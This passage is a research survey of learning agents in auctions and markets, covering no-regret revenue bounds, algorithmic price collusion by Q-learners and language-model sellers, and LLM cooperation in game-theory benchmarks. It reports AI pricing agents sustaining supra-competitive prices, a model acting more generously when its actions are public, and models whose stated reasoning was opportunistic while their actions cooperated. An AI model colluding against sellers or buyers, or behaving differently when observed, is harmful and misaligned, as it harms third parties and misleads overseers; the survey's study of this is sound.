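When every bidder is a no-regret learner, their joint play approaches the set of coarse equilibria, patterns of bidding in which no bidder would gain by switching to one fixed bid throughout. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, worked out the least a seller can earn in such an equilibrium.

Their worst case has two bidders who both value the item at 1. In each round they submit the same bid as each other, and each wins half the time. The common bid varies from round to round, and the chance that it is no higher than $x$ is

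$$F(x)=\frac{1}{e\,(1-x)}\qquad\text{for } 0\le x\le 1-\frac1e$$

The common bid is zero in 37 per cent of rounds and never exceeds about 0.63. On average the seller collects $1-2/e$, or about 0.26, and each bidder earns $1/e$, or about 0.37. A bidder who switched to a fixed bid of $x$ would win with probability $F(x)$, the chance that the common bid is lower, and would earn $1-x$ from each win. The bidder's average payoff would still be $1/e$ for any $x$ up to about 0.63, and would be lower for any higher $x$. Neither bidder therefore has any regret, although the seller receives only about a quarter of the competitive price.

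Both bidders still miss profit they could easily earn. In a round where the common bid is 0.30, each earns 0.35 on average but could earn 0.69 by bidding 0.31. A bidder can't capture this profit with a fixed bid, because a bid high enough to win when the common bid is high overpays when it is low.

Feldman and colleagues prove that revenue in a coarse equilibrium never falls below 26 per cent of the second-highest value. Welfare stays above 81 per cent of the maximum if nobody bids more than their value. The seller's guaranteed revenue rises quickly with more bidders. If $n$ bidders all have the same value, the seller receives at least a fraction $1-n/e^{\,n-1}$ of it, which is 59 per cent with three bidders, 80 per cent with four and 91 per cent with five.

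The guarantee is weaker when the item's value changes and learners measure regret only against fixed bids. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which an item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to both of two bidders. Both can see the value, and they bid 0 when it is 0 and 1/3 when it is 1. Each earns 1/6 on average. A bidder who switched to a fixed bid just above 1/3 would always win, but would pay for a worthless item half the time, and so would still earn no more than 1/6. The seller collects a third of the item's average value.

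Zhang shows that with no-regret bidders, the worst-case revenue of a first-price auction is always above zero and rises with the number of bidders. The worst-case revenue of a second-price auction is zero, because one bidder can bid high while the others bid nothing. By this measure the first-price auction is safer, the reverse of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found with Q-learners. The two results are compatible because Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated one particular learning rule rather than looking for the worst case among no-regret bidders.

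If ordinary algorithms avoid the worst patterns, the no-regret property cannot be the reason, though this theory does not show that they will reach those patterns. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* makes the same point about bidders who adjust their bids in small steps towards higher profit.

That 2026 paper reports that, for some distributions of bidders' values, coarse equilibria far from the competitive one remain no matter how finely the auction divides the possible bids. Such learners still tend to converge to the competitive equilibrium in practice, so the explanation must lie in how they adjust.

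Having no swap regret is a stricter standard. Swap regret compares what a learner earned with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one bid with another, for example by bidding 0.31 each time it had bid 0.30. Bidders with no swap regret approach a correlated equilibrium. Feldman and colleagues prove that when bidders' values are fixed and known, the seller receives at least the second-highest value in every correlated equilibrium of this auction.

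That result concerns the limit, and convergence might take too long to matter. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) bounds the number of rounds needed. If bids come in steps of $1/k$, average revenue is within about $3/k+\varepsilon$ of the second-highest value after a number of rounds proportional to $k^5/\varepsilon^2$. With steps of 0.05 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 320 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The paper's experiments suggest that bids converge faster than the bound guarantees.

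### Learners that follow averages

Many common algorithms satisfy a different condition, called mean-based learning, in which the learner rarely chooses an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below that of another action. Examples include multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate and Exp3, a no-regret rule for bidders who see only the result of the bid they made.

Such learners eventually stop making the low bids of the worst coarse equilibrium. Suppose again that two bidders value the item at 1 and bid in steps of 0.05. A mixture that is nearly always 0.10 and occasionally 0.95 earns more on average than a bid of 0.05, whatever the rival bids. Against a rival's 0.05, the mixture wins outright, usually at 0.10, instead of tying. Against any higher bid, 0.05 earns nothing, while the mixture earns at least a little on average. So 0.10 or 0.95 must have a higher average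 payoff than 0.05, and both learners drop 0.05. The same argument then removes each bid from 0.10 to 0.85 in turn, leaving only 0.90 and 0.95.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, give the full result for bidders whose values never change. It depends on how many bidders share the highest value:

| Bidders with the highest value | Share of rounds in equilibrium tends to 100 per cent | Bidding strategies settle at an equilibrium |
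|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | Not always |
| One | Not always | Not always |

The last row is a problem for applying the theorem to real auctions, because in most of them a single bidder values the item most. A bidder with a lower value who keeps losing earns zero from each bid, so its average payoffs may give it no reason to keep bidding high enough to push up the leader's bid.

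### Why foresight matters

The mean-based condition is also fragile, because multiplicative weights no longer meets it if the learning rate shrinks over time, as it does in many implementations. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, replace it with a condition that more learners meet. They call an action empirically dominated if some other single action would have earned more in almost every round so far. A domination-avoiding agent learns to almost never play such actions. The class includes all mean-based learners, multiplicative weights with a shrinking rate, and learners with no swap regret. It also includes agents that run a separate copy of such a learner for each of finitely many situations, so an agent with memory can qualify.

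Nisan and Zerah prove that when these agents play any finite game against one another, they end up avoiding every action that repeated elimination would remove. Their main application is a market with two sellers. In a simple version, the sellers have no costs, and one that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$ gets a share $1/(1+e^{\,p-q})$ of the customers. Each seller earns 1 at the competitive price of 2, but would earn 5 if both charged 10.

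Suppose 10 is the highest price allowed. The best reply to a rival charging 10 is about 8.05, and the best reply to a rival charging less is lower. A price of 8.05 therefore earns more than any higher price, whatever the rival charges, and both agents learn to stay at or below 8.05. The best reply to 8.05 is about 6.37. Repeating the step gives 4.99, then 3.92, and eventually a price close to 2. The same process eliminates prices that are too low, working upward from the bottom.

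In the same market, Nisan and Zerah also construct no-regret learners that reach arbitrarily high prices. But when they simulated multiplicative weights and another standard no-regret algorithm, prices converged to the competitive level.

Their proof doesn't carry over directly to first-price auctions. In their market, a seller with a high price still keeps a few customers and would win more with a lower price. In an auction, all losing bids earn zero, so no bid earns more than another against every possible rival bid, and the elimination never starts. Almost none of the bids in the worst coarse equilibrium above are empirically dominated, so a domination-avoiding bidder could in principle keep playing it, but a mean-based or no-swap-regret bidder could not.

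The Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues are not domination-avoiding, because they have foresight. They can learn that a price cut leads to a price war and decide not to cut. A domination-avoiding agent has to cut its price if doing so has almost always earned more in the round itself. The main limitation of the result, according to Nisan and Zerah, is that sufficiently clever agents will not meet this condition.

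Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, provides evidence that better learners can use foresight to collude sooner. He tested soft actor-critic algorithms, which use neural networks to choose prices from a continuous range and aim to maximise long-run average profit. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learners. In 36 per cent of his tests, the rival's punishment made a one-period price change unprofitable. In the rest, the gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a per cent. At one period per hour, 50,000 periods still take almost six years. Frick's market also had two identical sellers and never changed.

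Foresight is a poor explanation for the low bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, though, because their Q-learners had no memory of past bids.

### Changing the settings or the rival

In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) repeated that auction with the same values and the same 19 possible bids. They did 100 runs of half a million auctions for each setting. They got the same low bids when they used Banchio and Skrzypacz's settings.

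The result depended heavily on those settings. In the original version, each Q-learner starts with an estimate of 100 for every bid, more than any bid could earn. When Bichler and colleagues started the estimates at zero and let the learners keep experimenting at a constant rate, bids converged to the equilibrium. With the same constant experimentation but high starting estimates, bids cycled and often returned to low levels. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids close to the equilibrium, and giving the two learners different settings did so at least partly.

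Two Exp3 bidders quickly reached the equilibrium, as the theory of mean-based learners predicts. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 bidder also reached it, but more slowly. Most other combinations of standard algorithms converged to it too. The main exception was UCB1, a rule that favours bids it has seldom tried. Two UCB1 bidders kept their bids low, much as the original Q-learners had. UCB1 and one other simple rule also sometimes ended below the equilibrium against certain Q-learners.

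Bichler and colleagues conclude that collusion is the exception among these algorithms. This fairly describes their simulations but is not a forecast for real markets, because how often low bids occur depends on which algorithms bidders use. Identical learners could be common if many bidders buy the same software and use the same default settings. The published version of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* is more careful, stating that its results do not make algorithmic collusion unlikely in real advertising markets.

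### Language models that differ from each other

Fish and colleagues found that two competing copies of the same language model set high prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether such prices persist when the sellers differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025. The agents saw their own prices, sales and profits but not the demand formula. "Patient" agents were prompted to maximise profit over a long horizon, and "myopic" agents over a short one.

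| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Two myopic models | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
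| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Neither kind of Q-learner sustained high prices with a language model at any point in 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner could not interpret the model's attempts to signal cooperation. Like Bichler and colleagues' mixed pairings, this result suggests that collusion depends on the learners being similar. However, two language models of different sizes still sustained high prices. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, and they settled at almost the same level as two equal models would have, but more slowly.

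The effect of patience is harder to reconcile with earlier work. When Fish and colleagues told their agents that early profit is better than late profit, prices hardly moved, whereas here a short horizon eliminated the price rise. The wording of the instructions may fully explain the difference, because telling agents that money loses value over time is much weaker than ordering them to consider only the near future.

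Adding sellers did not steadily lower prices either. Three sellers charged further above the competitive price than two did. Part of the reason may be that a third seller lowers the competitive price, which leaves more room above it. With four sellers, high prices took longer to appear and were less stable, and with five they never became established. These results fit the usual economic view that collusion is difficult in large groups, but they come from one model family in one type of market.

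### High prices without collusion

Prices can rise above the competitive benchmark without collusion, although all of these studies treat such prices as the sign of it. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) shows this by simulating four power generators that learn what price to ask for their electricity. An operator buys the cheapest supply that the transmission lines can carry to customers. When a line is full, a generator on the far side may face no effective competition and can charge more without cooperating with the others.

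The study trained the generators in 18 versions of this market. Markups were modest when the lines had ample capacity and much higher when they were constrained. The study then applied three tests to three of the constrained markets that looked suspicious.

The first test forced one generator to pursue short-term profit, to see whether the others would punish it by lowering their asking prices and then raise them back to the old level. Another test retrained all the generators with almost no memory and little weight on future profit. In the last test, the generators took turns making whichever move was most profitable immediately. If they had been colluding, the first moves should be profitable, but the competition that followed should leave them worse off than before.

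Results from two of the three markets, both with low demand, were consistent with tacit collusion on every test. Results from the third were not consistent with it on any test, although prices there were also above the competitive level. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the third market's prices to market power that the network created.

Even in the two collusive cases, the retraining test gave mixed results. Short-sighted generators no longer punished a deviation, but their asking prices didn't systematically fall. The network was apparently holding prices up as well, so the test cannot show how much of the markup came from collusion. The researchers chose the three cases because they looked suspicious, so finding collusion in two of them doesn't indicate how common it would be in general.

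### Ad exchanges after 2019

The largest real test of learning bidders began when Google and other ad exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions. Advertisers had complained that sellers were setting opaque minimum prices in the second-price auctions. Many publishers were already collecting first-price bids from several exchanges and passing on the best one, and the mix of formats complicated bidding.

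According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, some studies found that bids fell after the switch to first-price auctions, and some exchanges reported significant revenue losses. Bidders took time to adapt, partly because anyone who started shading their bids before the others did would have lost more auctions.

Lower bids alone are not evidence of collusion, because competitive bidders also bid below their value in a first-price auction. A lasting loss of revenue is stronger evidence, since revenue equivalence predicts no such loss when bidders are symmetric and maximise profit. But exchanges have trouble showing that the switch to first-price auctions caused the loss. They switched at different times, so advertisers could move their spending between them. Prices also vary with the season, the day of the week, the publisher and the state of the economy. Above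 all, researchers rarely know what an ad was worth to each bidder, so they cannot tell a colluding bidder from one who valued the ad less.

Bidders' objectives offer an explanation that doesn't involve collusion. Advertisers usually give a fixed budget to a specialist bidding platform and judge the platform by return on investment, which is the profit divided by the amount spent. If an ad is worth $v$ and costs $p$, the return is $(v-p)/p$. Bidding the full value is still the best policy in a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction a lower bid that still wins improves the return both by raising the profit and by reducing the amount it is divided by.

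*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* derives the equilibrium for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a minimum price of $r$. With two bidders, each bids

$$b=\frac{v}{1+\ln (v/r)}$$

If $r$ is 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.25, about half what a profit-maximiser would bid. Under the paper's revenue formulas, the seller then earns an average of about 0.18 in the first-price auction, 45 per cent less than the roughly 0.34 it earns in the second-price auction. With more bidders and a small minimum price, each bids roughly $\frac{n-2}{n-1}$ of its value, as a profit-maximiser would with one fewer rival. With five bidders, the seller's loss is only about 6 per cent.

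In simulations with three such bidders, learning algorithms moved towards the computed equilibrium and did not systematically bid below it. The explanation therefore doesn't require bidders who can solve equations, but it does depend on what bidding platforms actually try to maximise. Platforms keep their objectives confidential, and these may combine returns with other targets, such as spending the budget on time.

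Studies of real auction data have found that bids are consistent with no-regret learning. That doesn't rule out collusion, because the pattern with 26 per cent revenue is also consistent with no-regret learning.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

An exchange could settle much of this by randomly assigning ads to first-price and second-price auctions over the same months, which would remove the effects of season, publisher and economic conditions. Bidders must not be able to shift their budgets between the two groups, or each format would affect bidding in the other. The exchange already has every bid, but some bidding platforms would also have to disclose their values and objectives.

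If the revenue gap arises because platforms maximise return on investment, it should be large with two bidders and small with five, and each platform's bids should be close to the best available for its stated objective. If the learners have failed to find the equilibrium, a profit-maximising platform's records should show that slightly higher bids would have earned it more. Replacing one platform's algorithm should then raise its rivals' bids too, as it did in Bichler and colleagues' simulations. If platforms are keeping bids low through punishment, a temporary increase in one platform's bids, arranged with the exchange, should make its rivals bid more aggressively before they return to their old, low bids.

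## Whether the game or the agent's training decides what happens

Researchers who expect efficient auctions, collusion or conflict all predict behaviour from payoffs. If payoffs determine behaviour, agents that face the same game with the same information should act much alike, whoever built them. Researchers can easily test this with language models by sending the same prompt to models from many developers. Any lasting difference in play must come from how the developers built and trained their models.

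### Twenty-five models, one set of games

Affonso ran 51,906 complete games, each between a model and an opponent. The models played alike when the task was to outbid, outguess or match the other player. In second-price auctions, for example, they generally bid close to what the item was worth to them. They differed far more in ten games about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games about paying into a common fund. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 71.5 per cent of the time. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

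Affonso's explanation is that all the models learn mathematics and logic from similar text, which makes them similarly good at competing, while each developer trains its models to behave well in its own way. The four most capable Claude models fit this account, with cooperation rates between 69 and 71.5 per cent. Other developers' models changed a lot between versions. OpenAI's "Mini" models fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o) to 38.5 (GPT-4.1) and 6.3 (GPT-5), yet GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, twice as often as GPT-5.3. Google's "Flash" models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over three generations, while its "Pro" model fell from 56.2 to 35.7 per cent between Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1. Upgrading an agent's model could therefore make it behave very differently, even with the same prompt.

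Some of the gap between models also arose because they did not all face the same opponents. The nine most capable models played only against scripted strategies, such as copying the other player's last move. The other sixteen also played one another, and many of them rarely cooperated. Opus 4.6 was responding to cooperation in 72 per cent of rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 50 per cent. Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 5.1 per cent after a defection. At those rates, opponents as cooperative as Opus's would have raised Haiku's cooperation by about 14 percentage points, closing nearly half the gap between the two. This is a rough estimate, since opponents also react to how a model plays. More cooperative opponents would have made almost no difference to GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated.

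The final round is a better test of self-interest, because the models knew how long each game would last and nobody can retaliate after the last move. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, as a self-interested player would if it had cooperated only to keep the other side cooperating. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that it values cooperation for its own sake, but cannot rule out that it simply doesn't reason about the end of the game. The prompts, as Affonso describes them, contained no instruction to maximise earnings, so Opus may have had goals other than points, and theories of self-interested agents don't predict how such a player would act.

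The models differed much less in chicken. Affonso's risk index is the share of rounds in which a model took the risky action in chicken, and it was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. Two copies of such a model, choosing independently, would crash less than once in 100 meetings. Affonso also included a version with a heavier penalty for crashing, which could have tested the prediction that players swerve more when a crash is worse. But the paper gives no separate figure for that version, and most models already swerved so often that a heavier penalty could have changed little.

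### The same games as stories

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models realistic high-stakes situations instead of bare payoffs in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They started with a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks and had GPT-5.1 turn those involving several parties into short scenarios, each structured as one of six two-player games. Of the 1,535 scenarios that passed their checks, 490 were prisoner's dilemmas and 379 were games of chicken. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended rapid deployment.

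The model advises one party on a single decision. In the main test, each model advised both parties separately, so it was in effect playing a copy of itself. Every scenario has numerical payoffs between −10 and 10, which the models did not see in this test. A pair of choices counts as correct if no other pair has a higher total payoff.

In chicken, unlike the other five games, the correct answer depends on the exact payoffs. In the matrix used here, the total is 12 if both drivers swerve and 9 if only one does, so only mutual swerving would count as correct. If going straight against a driver who swerves paid 10 instead of 7, both outcomes would total 12 and both would count. If it paid 11, mutual swerving would count as wrong, although the game would still be chicken. Cobben and colleagues report that ties are common in their chicken scenarios. A high score therefore means that crashes were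 rare, but in some of the correct cases only one side may have given way.

Scores in chicken averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.36 for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.5. Nine of the fifteen models scored between 0.87 and 0.92. In the prisoner's dilemma, scores averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.02 for Grok 4.1 Fast to 0.98 for Opus 4.5.

Some models behaved very differently when the game changed. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.08 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.87 in chicken, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18 and 0.91. Both usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting paid more whatever the other side did, and usually gave way in chicken, where a clash would have been disastrous. Payoffs explain these two models' behaviour well, but they poorly explain that of Opus 4.5, which cooperated in almost every prisoner's dilemma even though defecting was the self-interested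 choice.

A high score in chicken can come just as easily from caution as from concern for the other driver. If a crash scored −10 in the matrix used here, two self-interested drivers would both swerve 85 per cent of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

### Why yielding paid among ten open models

Two models from the same developer can also play chicken in opposite ways. In the tests by Mammadli and colleagues, Granite 4.1 8B nearly always went straight, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible payoff) to 100 (the best), the 8B model averaged 69.6, the 3B model 87.5 and the 30B model 87.3. A developer's general approach to training can't explain such a difference within one model family.

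Yielding did well because each model played the others in the pool, and several of them went straight often enough to make a crash a real danger. Mammadli and colleagues used a game platform's default payoffs, which may differ from the matrix used here, but the same reasoning applies.

| Share of opponents who go straight | Average payoff from swerving | Average payoff from going straight |
|---|---|---|
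| None | 6 | 7 |
| One in five | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| One in three | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Half | 4 | 3.5 |
| All | 2 | 0 |

With these payoffs, yielding is better once more than a third of opponents go straight. If all its opponents had always yielded, the 8B model would have earned more than the other models in its family. When a later experiment added opponents that could learn which model to use, the 8B model's score rose to 78.2 and the 3B model's fell to 86.7. Opponents that had learned to yield would produce this pattern, though Mammadli and colleagues did not test this explanation.

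The same ten models scored between 69.4 and 74.3 in a second-price auction. Granite 3B came first there too, because it always bid its true value. The models' bids may have differed more than this narrow range suggests, since small mistakes in this auction reduce profit only slightly. For example, if a bidder with a value of 0.6 bids 0.5 against one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it gives up less than 3 per cent of its expected profit.

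Results like these take many repetitions to establish. In chicken, the largest gap between two models' average scores was 22 per cent of the overall average, but a single model's score typically varied by 36 per cent from run to run. Mammadli and colleagues played each pairing 300 times and found that about 150 runs were enough to detect most of the detectable differences. About five are often enough for an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark. The nine most capable models in Affonso's study played each scripted opponent once per game. Their overall cooperation rates are based on dozens of games and are accurate to within about ten percentage points, but their results in chicken are based on far fewer.

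If each model has a habitual way of playing, choosing a model amounts to choosing a strategy. Mammadli and colleagues had programs pick one of the ten models in each of 300 rounds against an unknown opponent. The most successful program used Thompson sampling, which estimates how well each model does and how uncertain that estimate is. Each round, it draws a random value from every model's estimated range and uses the model with the highest draw. It therefore tries many models early on and gradually settles on the ones that do best.

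In chicken, this program's payoff score was 87.4, close to the 88.9 of a selector that was given its opponent's identity and each model's past results against that opponent. But on the main measure, which weighted payoffs and low running costs equally, the program scored 85.1, while using Mistral-Nemo 12B every time scored 91.9. A language model that chose based on a log of past results scored only 61.0. The study tested learning selectors on both sides only in a market game, where versions of Thompson sampling designed for changing opponents did worse than plain Thompson sampling.

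### A stable character or a reading of the prompt

Sceptics reply that a short, abstract game measures how a model interprets a particular prompt, not a disposition it would also show in real work. Comparing the two largest studies, which have seven models in common, lends this some support.

| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's repeated games | Score in Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas | Score in their chicken scenarios |
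|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 75% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% | 66% |

The correlation between the first two columns is almost exactly zero. The Claude models rank high in both, but Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B swap places. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the studies differ in more than wording, because Affonso's games lasted several rounds and included more than the prisoner's dilemma. Still, a measurement of general cooperativeness should not depend this much on the test. Llama 3.3 70B is also inconsistent in chicken. It scored 0.87 on the stories but averaged 69.9 in Mammadli and colleagues' bare version, about the same as the Granite model that almost always went straight.

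Cobben and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding the numerical payoffs to their stories. Averaged over 14 models, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points, while welfare-maximising play fell by 10.6. The fall was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Flash, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. When they removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma, leaving only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action 91 per cent of the time on average.

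Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found much the same in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Eight of their nine models defected almost every time. Two of those eight had cooperated far more often in Affonso's repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 about 40 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash about 57 per cent. Differences in training seem to affect behaviour least when the prompt contains only the game and its payoffs favour one action. They seem to matter more when the models have a story to interpret or a relationship to maintain, or when the game has several equilibria, as chicken does.

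Kundu and colleagues then told the models how similar their opponent was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six models went from always defecting at 0 to always cooperating at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, and never cooperated at 100. In their written reasoning, the models nearly always cited their own payoff and seldom the total for both players. They differed over whether a similar opponent's choice should count as evidence of what their own choice would bring, so two equally selfish agents can play the same game differently.

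An opponent's behaviour can matter more than the choice of model. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated at similar rates of 52 to 57 per cent. They cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous opponents but 18 per cent with opponents that tried to exploit them. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 144 games, in which models chose the action that game theory prescribes 71 to 89 per cent of the time.

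Small models can behave too erratically to be usefully described as having a character. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters switched actions between consecutive rounds 64 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 19 per cent when the players could send each other one sentence before the game.

Other evidence suggests that models do have tendencies that carry over between situations. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. According to a summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, a model's choices in five to ten scenarios were enough to predict about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones. MATS also reports that some model families responded in opposite ways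 to the same instruction to be rational, so a prompt's effect depends partly on the model. A model's apparent character still depends partly on the prompt. For example, one sentence had a large effect on Fish and colleagues' pricing agents. In a setting far from an abstract game, Anthropic's three agents on a shared server ended their conflict very differently depending on the model version.

Affonso compared finished products, which differ in size, data and many other ways besides how their developers taught them to behave. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of that teaching, because it compares models from 23 families before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models predicted what people had done in games. In single-round games, the assistants' predictions were closer to the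 Nash equilibrium than those of the raw versions. In repeated games such as bargaining, the raw versions predicted people's moves far better. This training evidently changes how a model predicts play, but predicting other people's moves is different from choosing one's own.

Even a consistent record of cooperation may be misleading. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored the actions, reasoning and statements of 11 models and 50 people across 24 mixed-motive games. Some models cooperated while their written reasoning was opportunistic, and people were more consistent across the three measures. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models compared, scored the reasoning.

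### Newer models

Developers have released newer versions of all the leading closed models in these studies. The most recent ones Affonso tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cobben and colleagues could not repeat their tests on Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro because the developers had withdrawn both. Cooperation rates changed by 20 points or more between neighbouring versions, so the old figures are a poor guide to how the newer versions behave. The open models that Mammadli and colleagues used are easier to check, because anyone can keep a copy.

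Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either large study on newer models, but some related experiments include newer models. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT Sol 5.6 chose how to divide credits and tasks between itself and another model. It gave more weight to the other model's credits when its actions were public. If a model believes a test is public, the test could therefore overstate how generous the model will be in private.

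*CLASHarness* (2026) tests models on computer tasks in which agents come into conflict. Claude Opus 5 passed 25.2 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 24.5 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 20.3 per cent, while the older Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 3 per cent. These tasks are more realistic than a payoff table, but the pass rate measures how well a model copes with conflict and does not show how willing it is to yield.

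### What would settle the matter

A convincing test would use games that no model has seen, with forecasts fixed in advance. *GENSTRAT* (2026) did this for playing strength, generating ten new games and fixing its predictions of each model's strength before play began. Over 440 matches, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.96. A similar study of cooperation and yielding could compare a forecast based only on the payoffs with one that also uses each model's record in other games. If the record adds nothing, the game determines what happens. If it improves the forecast even after researchers rewrite the prompts, reorder the options and turn the payoffs into a story, training has given the models dispositions. If it helps only while the wording stays the same, the sceptics are right about what these tests measure. Developers could go further by running the same games on copies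 of one model from before and after each stage of training.

In chicken, a simpler experiment could distinguish self-interest from a habit of yielding. A researcher would tell the model to maximise its own payoff and show it a long record of an opponent's moves. On the matrix used here, the model does better by going straight against an opponent who has gone straight at random in a fifth of past rounds, and by swerving against one who has done so in half of them. A self-interested model should change its move accordingly, whereas one with a fixed habit would make the same move against both opponents. With at least 150 runs for each opponent, and both a plain and a story version of the prompt, the experiment would also show whether the wording changes the model's choice.

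## Who gains and who loses when agents coordinate

Studies of how models play games usually count cooperation as a success. That suits chicken, where a crash hurts both drivers and avoiding it rarely hurts anyone else. In an auction, bidders who cooperate usually do so at the seller's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls such unwanted cooperation collusion. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, warns that cooperation may be undesirable when the agents disregard everyone else's payoffs. So part of the dispute over self-interested agents is about whose payoffs to count.

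### How bidders can divide the seller's share

Suppose two bidders, with values uniform between 0 and 1 as before, agree to bid zero and toss a coin for the item. The result of the toss doesn't depend on their values, so the winner's value averages 1/2. Each bidder wins half the time and pays nothing, so each one's average payoff is 1/4.

| | Seller | Each bidder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
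| Both bid zero and toss a coin | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both bid zero and the higher value wins | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The coin toss costs the seller 1/3 but raises the two bidders' combined payoff by only 1/6. The other 1/6 is lost because half the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less. A bidder with value $v$ still prefers the agreement, since the expected payoff is $v/2$, compared with $v^2/2$ under competition.

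To recover the missing sixth, the bidders have to find out who has the higher value. They can't just ask each other, because each would claim a high value. If each were supposed to bid a tenth of its value, a bidder with a value of 0.3 could bid 0.1, as if its value were 1, and almost always win. McAfee and McMillan (1992) showed in *Bidding rings* that a cartel whose members cannot pay one another can do no better than submit identical bids.

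If the members can pay one another, the cartel in effect auctions the item again among themselves. Suppose the higher bidder in this private auction takes the item and pays its bid to the other member. Let $s$ be the bidding rule. A bidder with value $v$ who bids as though its value were $z$ expects

$$z\,\big(v-s(z)\big)+\int_z^1 s(w)\,dw$$

The second term is what the bidder receives when it loses. For $z=v$ to be the best choice, the rule must satisfy $v=2s(v)+v\,s'(v)$, which $s(v)=v/3$ does. The bidder with the higher value now always wins, and a bidder with value $v$ expects to earn $v^2/2+1/6$. That is 1/6 more than it would earn by competing, whatever its value, so the two members equally split the 1/3 that the seller loses. Either agreement still needs a deterrent, such as the threat of a bidding war, to stop a member from secretly outbidding the other in the main auction.

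When both bidders have the same known value for the item, the total gain is the same whichever one wins, and low bids only shift money from the seller to the winner. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners both valued the item at 1, so the seller and bidders together gained 1 whether the seller collected 0.95 or 0.24.

### Why collusion can pass an efficiency test

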